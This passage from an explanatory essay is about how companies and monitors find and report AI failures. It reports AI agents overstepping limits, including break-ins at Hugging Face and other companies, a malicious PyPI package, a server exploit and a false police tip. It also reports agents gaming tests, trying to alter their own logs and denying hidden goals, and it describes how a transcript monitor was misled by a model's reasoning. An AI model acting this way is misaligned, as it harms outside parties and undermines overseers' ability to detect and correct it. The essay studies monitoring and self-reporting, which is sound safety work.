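Pfaff and Sanchirico would prefer to raise the fine for companies that have not looked for violations. With a fine of about 33, such a company would also expect to pay 10 and would gain nothing from ignorance. But regulators can rarely see how hard a company has searched, so they suggest basing fines on things regulators can see, such as how they detected the violation and whether the company disclosed and fixed it.

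### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is quiet repair, in which a company fixes a failure it has found and tells nobody. If the repaired failure has only a 2% chance of coming to light, the expected loss from silence is 0.6 (0.02 × 30), and the company will report only if the penalty for reporting is lower. The repair protects the company's own customers, but other companies with the same failure learn nothing.

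The model also treats the company as one person, but the manager who would pay for the search may not be the one who would take the blame for a scandal three years later. Knowledge can raise *F*, because a company that found a failure and did nothing looks reckless. The model also assumes that the company knows *q*, which it can't for a failure that nobody has imagined. Some companies search simply because they do not want to hurt anyone.

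### What reporting costs an AI developer

For an AI developer, a regulator's fine may be the smallest part of *s*. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a report of an earlier case can show that the company knew about the problem. If filing a report adds a 5% chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit, that risk alone brings *s* to 1.5, which is too high for the company in the example to search.

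Companies can reduce that risk by having a lawyer direct the investigation, because US courts often let them keep such work confidential. This legal privilege can also block feedback inside the company. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers handling data breaches often told technical investigators not to put their recommendations in writing, which left engineers with less information for preventing another breach.

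Companies also stay silent to protect trade secrets. A useful account of an AI failure may reveal how the developer trained the model or which safeguards it relies on, and competitors can learn from it without sharing anything in return. Confidential sharing helps. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by the non-profit MITRE where companies can confidentially report tampering with models, voice cloning and other malicious acts. The company is usually the victim in these cases, which makes them easier to report than its own mistakes.

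Employees may want to report a failure that their company would rather keep quiet. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an unanticipated failure often breaks no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and to stop using contracts that forbid criticism.

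California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on their reports, which is a good way to counter the feeling that reports vanish. But the threshold for protection is high. An engineer who has only seen AI agents leaving each other notes would have trouble showing that it was met.

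### What listed companies disclose to investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors in public filings about material risks and events, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how many known AI failures appear in these filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the public AI Incident Database and could link 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

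Seven of the 307 incidents could be identified in the filings, which described four specifically and mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, for the other three. In another 278 cases, the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, but only 84 of these passages matched both the technology and the harm. The researchers found nothing related for the remaining 22.

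The count of seven is slightly uncertain and could be as low as five, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents classed as undisclosed and found nothing they had missed.

The incidents that did appear had usually cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 errors by generative AI.

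Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this is not evidence of concealment or lawbreaking. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and no US rule specifically required companies to report AI incidents. All 307 incidents were also already public, because the database is built from media reports. The study shows that filings are a poor source for learning about AI failures, but it cannot measure how many failures companies keep to themselves.

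A larger study supports the idea that companies disclose what costs them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents for which the company had made filings both before and after. The companies reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing.

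Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, named no such risk in its filings before or after the changes. Harms like this rarely give any one person a claim against the company, so *dF* in the model is close to zero.

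Incidents seldom led companies to change their disclosures. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so later in only 9% of those cases. Disclosure is still growing, and the share of incidents with no matching risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Matching by type is lenient, since one sentence about inaccurate AI output can count as disclosure of many different events. The study also excludes companies that were private, including OpenAI.

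Disclosing more can be a legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) presents the growing number of statements about AI as possible grounds for lawsuits. A vague warning is safer than an account of a particular failure, unless the warning describes something that has already happened as hypothetical. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated entry for AI incidents on the form that companies use to announce major events. The entry would cover only incidents material to investors, so most of the 307 would probably still be missing.

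### The case against safe harbours

The obvious way to lower *s* is a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report under stated conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered one since 1995. Under the original terms, a company that found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60 avoided the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. A company that found the violation another way avoided 75% of that part. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify. By 2000, 21 states had gone further and let companies keep audit findings out of court, and some also granted immunity.

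The legal scholar David Dana objected in 1996 that immunity weakens the incentive to prevent violations in the first place. The model shows how. Suppose the company in the example could spend 0.8 on a precaution that halves the chance of failure, from 20% to 10%. Its expected costs are then:

| Penalty | Neither | Precaution only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 whether discovered or reported | 1.8 | **1.7** | 7.6 | 5.1 |
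| 30 if discovered, 0 if reported | 1.8 | 1.7 | **1.6** | 2.1 |
| 70 if discovered, 6 if reported | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | **2.7** |

If reporting earns no discount on the penalty, the company's cheapest choice is to take the precaution and never search for failures. Full forgiveness leads the company to skip the precaution and search. Failures become twice as common, but the company finds and repairs them. The public is better off if the repairs come before anyone gets hurt, and may be worse off if they come after.

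The last row shows the reply to Dana, who largely accepted it. If the law raises the penalty for failures that outsiders discover and keeps a moderate one for failures that the company reports, the company does best to take the precaution and search as well. But a start-up that can't pay a penalty of 70 won't fear it much more than one of 30, and a higher penalty for being caught also gives companies a reason to hide evidence.

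*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's safe-harbour policy were minor compared with those the agency discovered itself. Companies may have kept serious violations quiet, but the policy also excluded violations that caused serious harm, which partly explains the result.

The objection about victims is harder to answer. If a company can keep its own investigation out of court, someone its product has injured may be unable to prove what went wrong. Secrecy also keeps information from the wider public. In Denmark, the public gets summaries and statistics about aviation safety but cannot read the reports.

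Defenders of safe harbours reply that without protection the document would often not exist. Colorado could not have found the ethanol in Coors' files if Coors had never looked for it. That argument works for failures that only a voluntary search would reveal, but not for those the company would have learned about anyway, through customer complaints, for instance. The EPA's larger discount for systematic audits roughly follows this distinction.

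A narrower safe harbour could reduce the regulator's fine and protect the report itself, but leave victims free to sue and to prove the same facts from other evidence, such as system logs. Reporting might then still cost the company too much for it to go looking for failures. One way to reduce that cost is to compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974, and in exchange injured people gave up most of their right to sue. A similar fund for AI could pay people injured by a chatbot or a self-driving car, but it would do little for a newspaper that lost its readers because a search algorithm changed.

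## Can automated monitors find failures that nobody described?

A company is more likely to look for hidden failures when looking takes little effort, and software can read far more records than people can. But a monitor built from the design model misses any failure that the model leaves out, just as the dose checks accepted a child's wrong weight. One way around this is novelty detection, which flags activity that differs from past activity and so needs no description of the failure.

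### Fixed limits and unusual flights

An airliner records hundreds of measurements during a flight, including speed, engine power and flap settings. Airlines that monitor these recordings mostly look for exceedances, which are crossings of a fixed limit. A common one is descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute near the ground. People must choose each limit in advance, and a flight that stays just inside all of them raises no alert.

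Some flights are unusual only in how their measurements combine. Heavy aircraft approach the runway faster than light ones and need more engine power, so speed and power tend to rise together. Suppose one aircraft comes in with the speed of a heavy aircraft and the power of a light one, perhaps because it is descending too steeply. Its speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread) and its power is 1.5 below. About one flight in 15 is that fast, and about one in 15 uses that little power, so no sensible limit on speed or power alone would catch this flight. But if speed and power have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them, with both measured in standard deviations, has a standard deviation of only 0.45. This flight's gap is 3, nearly seven times that standard deviation.

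*Analysis of Flight Data Using Clustering Techniques for Detecting Abnormal Flights* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for finding such flights. The method lines up all flights at the same moment, such as touchdown, and turns each one into a list of measurements at fixed intervals. It then groups flights with similar lists and flags any that fit no group. The researchers tested it on 365 Boeing 777 flights and 25,519 Airbus A320 flights, and compared it with exceedance limits and an older novelty detector.

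Both novelty detectors found abnormal flights that mattered to safety and that the exceedance limits had missed. Clustering did better with continuous measurements such as speed, while the older method was more sensitive to switches and settings. Experts still had to examine the flagged flights, since a strong wind can make a safe landing look strange. Nobody had a complete list of the dangerous flights in the data, so the comparison could not measure what share of them each method caught.

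A method like this learns what is normal from what crews usually do. If most crews approach a certain airport too fast, the fast approaches will form their own group and the software won't flag them. It might even flag a crew that slowed down. A fixed speed limit would catch the fast approaches, so an airline needs both kinds of monitor.

### Unexpected pairs in drug reports

Drug regulators look for unexpected reactions to a drug by comparing how often a reaction appears in reports about that drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out the calculation in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*.

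Suppose a regulator holds 100,000 reports. Of the 1,000 about one drug, 20 mention liver failure. Of the 99,000 about other drugs, 100 mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 1,000) / (100 / 99,000) = 2% / 0.101% ≈ 20

Liver failure therefore makes up about 20 times as large a share of this drug's reports as of all other reports. The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. Software can calculate it for every pair of drug and reaction, so nobody needs to have suspected the drug. But every reaction needs a code, so the method can only find unexpected combinations of things that already have names. It would miss a new illness that clerks file under "other".

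When the three researchers applied the method to 15 new drugs in Britain, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation.

News coverage can prompt doctors to report one reaction to one drug, which raises the ratio without any change in the risk, so a ratio of 20 does not mean that the drug is 20 times as dangerous. The ratio is also unreliable when it rests on few reports. A single mention of liver failure among 50 reports on a drug would also give a ratio of about 20, so the British researchers required at least three reports of the reaction and a statistical test as well as a ratio of 2 or more.

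Another drug can also hide the signal. If a notorious painkiller accounted for 2,000 extra mentions of liver failure among the 99,000 other reports, the comparison figure would rise from 0.1% to 2.1%. The ratio for the first drug would fall from 20 to 0.94, making that drug look slightly safer than average.

An AI company could calculate the same ratio for complaints about a new AI model without knowing how much people had used each version.

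### What no detector can guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied algorithms that train only on normal data and then have to recognise data of a new kind. They called the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector it could choose, whatever the new data look like. They proved that in general no algorithm can do this.

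Suppose that 2% of correctly entered weights on the children's ward are 44 kilograms, and that one in ten later entries will be wrong. An algorithm trained only on correct weights has to decide whether to flag 44.

- If the wrong entries all read 44, the best detector flags that weight. It misjudges only the children who really weigh 44 kilograms, or 1.8% of all entries. A detector that let 44 through would misjudge 10%.
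- If the wrong entries all read 440, the best detector lets 44 through, flags 440 and makes no mistakes.

The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has to treat 44 the same way in both. In one of them it will do at least 1.8 percentage points worse than the best detector, even if it was trained on a billion correct weights.

Detection is difficult when normal and new data overlap, because a wrong entry can look exactly like a correct one. Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, the problem is not learnable in general if the possible inputs are unlimited and the algorithm can choose only from detectors of limited complexity. It is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and new data never overlap, and the algorithm can choose from practically every possible detector. They found that it is also learnable in some other cases, such as when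 both kinds of data are spread fairly evenly over the regions they occupy and some available detector separates them perfectly.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every new kind of data, but a detector that misjudges 1.8% of entries may still be well worth having. Designers can also reduce the overlap by collecting more information. If the software recorded age as well as weight, an entry of 44 kilograms for a five-year-old would stand out from the same entry for a twelve-year-old.

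### Nine real cases among 10,000 flags

Even a good monitor can produce an unusable list if the failure is rare. Suppose an AI company has a million records, 10 of which contain a real incident, and its monitor catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, the list would contain 9 real incidents and about 10,000 false alarms.

real incidents flagged: 0.9 × 10 = 9

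false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

A flag therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of pointing to a real failure. Reading all the flags, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours.

Even perfect detection would hardly help, since it would catch only one more real incident. For half the flags to mark real incidents, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson reached a similar figure of about one false alarm per 100,000 events for monitors that look for computer break-ins.

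A second monitor can shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 8 real incidents and 100 false alarms, which one person could read in a day or two. If both monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the gain is much smaller.

### Reading conversations in bulk

AI models can now do much of the reading. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and the AI model names each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst can then browse the groups without having told the system which topics to expect. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered them correctly 94% of the time.

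Clio's groups of conversations revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation in the network broke the rules, so a monitor checking them one at a time would have passed them all. Clio also showed that Anthropic's existing monitors had been wrongly flagging Dungeons & Dragons players for violence.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the idea to AI agents that operate a computer. An AI model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but a summary of many interactions might show that an account has done nothing except click on advertisements all day.

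Academic researchers have used similar tools on agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 tests of AI agents for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) and had AI models help inspect the transcripts, the records of everything an agent read, wrote and did. They found behaviour that nobody had reported before, including agents that misused credit cards when booking flights and agents that searched Hugging Face for the test itself instead of solving the task. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. The AI-assisted review had found a precursor to the break-in, though searching a public site is much less serious.

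The choice of questions still matters, and outsiders may ask different ones. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company worked with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

Grouping works best for things that happen often. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few people, so an event that happened once would not appear in its results. The most serious failures that Anthropic found in 2026 were one-time events.

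### How Anthropic found three break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs.

In all three, Claude's exercise was to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

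In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the last exercise, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

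Anthropic had not noticed any of this, and neither had the two victims it could reach at first. PyPI's automatic security system had removed the malicious package, but nobody had traced it to Claude. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this was single-loop correction, because the monitor dealt with the package but the people who could have closed the internet connection did not find out about the problem.

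Anthropic says that when the three incidents happened, it was monitoring some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often common events happen, but it is likely to miss rare ones. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of them.

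A much simpler check might have worked. These exercises were supposed to have no internet access, so any outside connection meant that something had gone wrong. An engineer could have written an alarm for that without anticipating a malicious Python package or any other way an AI model might use the connection. Such an alarm works only if someone has stated the rule and the alarm checks actual network traffic rather than the exercise's settings.

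### Would more general monitors have caught them?

In September, Anthropic tested monitors it had built for other purposes on the three incidents. The test is a rare measure of how well a monitor detects failures it was not designed to find.

The filters that stop the public from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three. But they were triggered at the instructions, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A harmless run of the same exercise would also have triggered them, so they could not have distinguished the six runs from the others. This is why Anthropic does not use them in these tests.

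Another monitor approves or denies each action that Claude proposes when it works on someone's computer. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's transcript looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor's instructions allowed.

The most important result for unanticipated failures came from a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, looking mainly for sabotage. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions but only around 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads an AI model's explanations can therefore pick up the same mistaken belief that led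 to the failure. Removing the explanations avoids this but loses evidence that is useful in other cases. For example, the same monitor caught the research model largely because that model had described the harm it had done.

### The searches widen

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it used AI agents to look for relevant transcripts in its July search. The agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The runs contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January.

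Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 380 working years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets the order wrong, because Anthropic had found all four before this search began.

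The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it misses little. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search. The reviewer was also an AI model, so it may have been open to the kind of persuasion that misled the sabotage monitor. Because the search starts from signs of internet access, it cannot find failures that leave no such signs.

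It was also looking for break-ins. On 9 October Anthropic reported a wider range of less serious cases from tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool. The model then found a flaw in a program on the university's server, used it to run commands there and finished its calculation. In another case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic called most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

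The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

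The instructions for this test forbade Claude to log in to sites or share personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had considered what Claude might give away or gain access to, but apparently not what it might tell a stranger. A monitor that checked Claude's actions against the instructions would have found nothing wrong.

Philadelphia's software marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. As with PyPI, an automatic filter limited the damage without alerting anyone who could change Claude's test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

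Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools blocked every reported case in testing. As with OpenAI's improved monitoring, this result is poor evidence of whether they would catch new failures.

### When the monitor is right and the reviewer is wrong

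Better detection does not help if people dismiss the results. Anthropic trains its AI models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, called training environments. Some are impossible to solve honestly or give high scores for cheating, and a model that trains on them can learn to cheat elsewhere. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the monitors flagged.

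Reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the reviewers had a growing queue, and dismissing a flag is quicker than repairing an environment.

Monitors for rare events are expected to raise many false alarms, but that doesn't excuse the dismissals here, because the flaws were common. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated them only after fixing them. If one environment in ten is faulty, half the flags will be correct even from a mediocre monitor that catches 90% of the faulty environments and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer used to monitors for rare events might expect far more false alarms than that. It would help to tell reviewers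 how often earlier flags of the same type were correct, and to have a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags.

To learn how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained an AI model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments it failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents, though it has not shown this.

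### What a description adds

Anthropic found three of the four break-ins because OpenAI had described a similar failure, and the fourth because it was preparing records for outside investigators. No novelty detector found any of them. The earliest of the first three had been in Anthropic's files since April, and finding all three took about a day once someone knew what to look for.

In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to search, the average cost of finding a failure is the cost of a search divided by the chance that the failure exists. Suppose a search for any strange behaviour costs $10 million and the company sees a 2% chance of finding something serious. Each discovery then costs $500 million on average. After a competitor reports a particular failure, the company can search for that failure alone, perhaps for $500,000, and has good reason to put the chance of finding it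 at 50%. The average cost per discovery falls to $1 million.

Describing the failure in advance also makes the results easier to judge. Nearly everything in a hacking test looks alarming, so there is no clear answer to whether a transcript is strange. Whether the run reached the internet can be answered from the record, and a reviewer can check that answer in minutes.

One organisation's report of a failure can lead many others to search for it. METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that agents had hacked anyone outside. The Next Web doubts that many companies could scan transcripts on Anthropic's scale, but smaller developers could still start where Anthropic did, with the tests most like the one in which the failure occurred.

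Describing a failure does not help find events that left no record. Anthropic generally keeps the transcripts of its benchmark tests, so in August it could still answer a question that nobody had thought to ask in January. A company that deletes such records after 30 days would have found nothing from before 23 June if it had run the same search on 23 July.

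## Can AI systems report their own failures?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the others' actions were "clearly unethical". OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning but had not turned them on for these tests, so the objection reached nobody who could stop the attack.

Self-reporting is attractive because nobody has to describe the failure in advance. If an agent guesses a password, the text it is working from contains a record of the guess, even if no monitor looks for guessed passwords. But the agent also has to recognise that the event matters, have a way to tell someone, and not be rewarded more for keeping quiet.

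Recognizing the failure is the hardest part to guarantee. Claude Mythos 5 treated the real systems it attacked as simulated, so it might well have answered no if Anthropic had asked whether it had done anything wrong. An accurate account of its actions would still have mentioned publishing a package on PyPI, and any engineer would have seen the problem. It is therefore safer to ask an agent what it did and have someone else judge whether that was a failure.

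### Asking when the work is done

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks with altered tests that no correct program could pass, so a model could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22% of these tasks, Opus 5.5 on 3% and Haiku 5.5 on 2%. In every case, the model wrote a program that returned the wrong answer the altered test required.

Each run ended as soon as the program passed. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the trick in any of their 52 cheats, and had mostly written no text for the user. Ghosh then asked the models to report what they had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. The models disclosed the trick in their reports for all 55 cheats, including three by Haiku. An AI model that read only the reports identified every cheat, while fixed rules applied to a log of the agents' actions caught 27.

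The models seem to have simply moved on without reporting the cheats, like a nurse who corrects a wrong dose and continues her shift, rather than to have hidden them. But 55 cases are too few to rule out that models would hide about one cheat in 20. These cheats were also simple, and the models lost nothing by admitting them.

### Training AI models to admit things

Some AI models deny their actions when asked about them, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of what they do. Developers have therefore tried to train models to report honestly.

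In December 2025, OpenAI published a method called confessions. It uses reinforcement learning, which gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The model answers a question and receives a reward for the answer. It then writes a separate account of how it behaved, which is rewarded only for honesty. The account does not affect the reward for the answer.

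Suppose a model cheats on a test and earns 1 point. If the developer takes the point away whenever the model admits cheating, the model gets 0 for admitting it and 1 for staying silent. If honesty is rewarded separately, the model keeps its point either way and earns another for an honest account, so it gets 2 for admitting it and 1 for staying silent. The FAA follows the same logic when it promises pilots not to use their reports against them. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) describes confessions as missing few cases of misbehaviour.

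Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on written examples:

1. They collected 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. The assistant answers correctly in one and wrongly in the other.
2. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.
3. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 conversations, none of which involved a hidden goal.
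4. They gave the model tasks with a secret second goal, such as sending the user's location to an outside address, and told it to keep the goal confidential.
5. They asked it whether it had a hidden goal, and what the goal was.

Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted a hidden goal when it had one, and falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

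Honesty about school facts carried over to questions about hidden goals, a very different situation. But those goals were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it could read. A bad habit picked up in training may not be written anywhere. Asking about harm also worked less well than asking about a hidden goal. The honesty training did not make the model any less likely to pursue the goal.

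Dietz and colleagues tested whether a model can report something that is not in its instructions. They used a version of Meta's Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population, and to deny doing so. They added a small set of extra weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and switched them on only after the model had answered. They then had the model review its answer.

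The model reported none of its exploits without the extra weights, but flagged 96.6% of the affected answers with them. An ordinary Llama that had never learned the quirks flagged 46.1% of the same answers from the text alone. Some of the difference may come from practice, since the ordinary Llama had no training in reviewing answers. But some of the first model's reviews described the invented quirks, which a model that had never learned them could not have known.

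In one version, the researchers left out every training example related to exploiting scores, and the model still flagged 96.3% of the affected answers. This is the most encouraging result for unanticipated failures, because the model reported a kind of misbehaviour its training examples had not covered. However, the team trained each version only once and published the results for the question wording that worked best.

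### Confessions to things that never happened

The best version in that study also flagged 4.7% of clean answers. At that rate, a million records with 10 real incidents would produce about 47,000 false confessions.

Some AI models confess falsely much more often than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked an ordinary Llama model about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, and it confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or less. One trait was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been true.

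A model can also give a detailed but false confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no implanted goal described having one, and the details depended largely on the question. Models that did have something to confess admitted it much more often in response to some questions than others.

An agent's report of its own failure is a reason to check the records, which the agent must not be able to edit. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to erase or alter their own logs to fool the automatic scoring, though the graders and monitors still received the true logs. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two actions from an automatic checker by rewriting the transcript it read, but a separate signed log kept a record of both.

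### A way out of impossible tasks

If an agent can report a broken task, it may have no reason to do the damage it would otherwise confess to afterward. Before the Hugging Face breach, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

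OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident. Difficulty itself probably explains part of the pattern, since the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the message board.

The message board grew out of a broken task. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. The agent had accurately reported a fault, but to other agents, which could not fix it. If the note had gone to OpenAI's staff, they could have learned about the fault two months before the breach.

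The attack might also have been shorter if the agents had asked a person about the scoring. Most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this belief. Gomez (2026) argues in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that a person could have corrected the belief if the agents had reported it.

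Ordinary scoring gives an agent no reason to report a broken task. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of being broken, and cheating has a 30% chance of earning 1 point. Cheating is worth 0.3 points on average, and stopping is worth nothing. If a correct report of a broken task earns half a point, reporting is worth 0.4 points on average, so reporting is better. But if every report earns half a point, correct or not, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a sound task does better by calling it broken. To reward only correct reports, the developer needs some training tasks that it knows are broken and others that it knows are sound.

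Letting models end a run by asking for human help can reduce cheating even without new training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which introduced the kind of altered tests that Ghosh used, gave models this option. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez tested which part of such an arrangement matters. Eight AI models from five companies worked on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers had real faults. Some had a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

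| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and they all solved about as many problems as before. Google's two Gemini models did all the remaining cheating. The policy had to name the forbidden tricks, so it would help less with a trick nobody had thought of, a limit the tool doesn't have. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the tool also came with instructions that reporting was better than gaming the tests.

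All but one of the 154 reports named the real fault. But although every problem had a known fault, agents with a reporting tool correctly reported it in only 21% of runs. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and code comments flagged the fault in 38% of runs, and the reports and monitor together caught it in 48%. Many agents had evidently noticed something wrong and not reported it.

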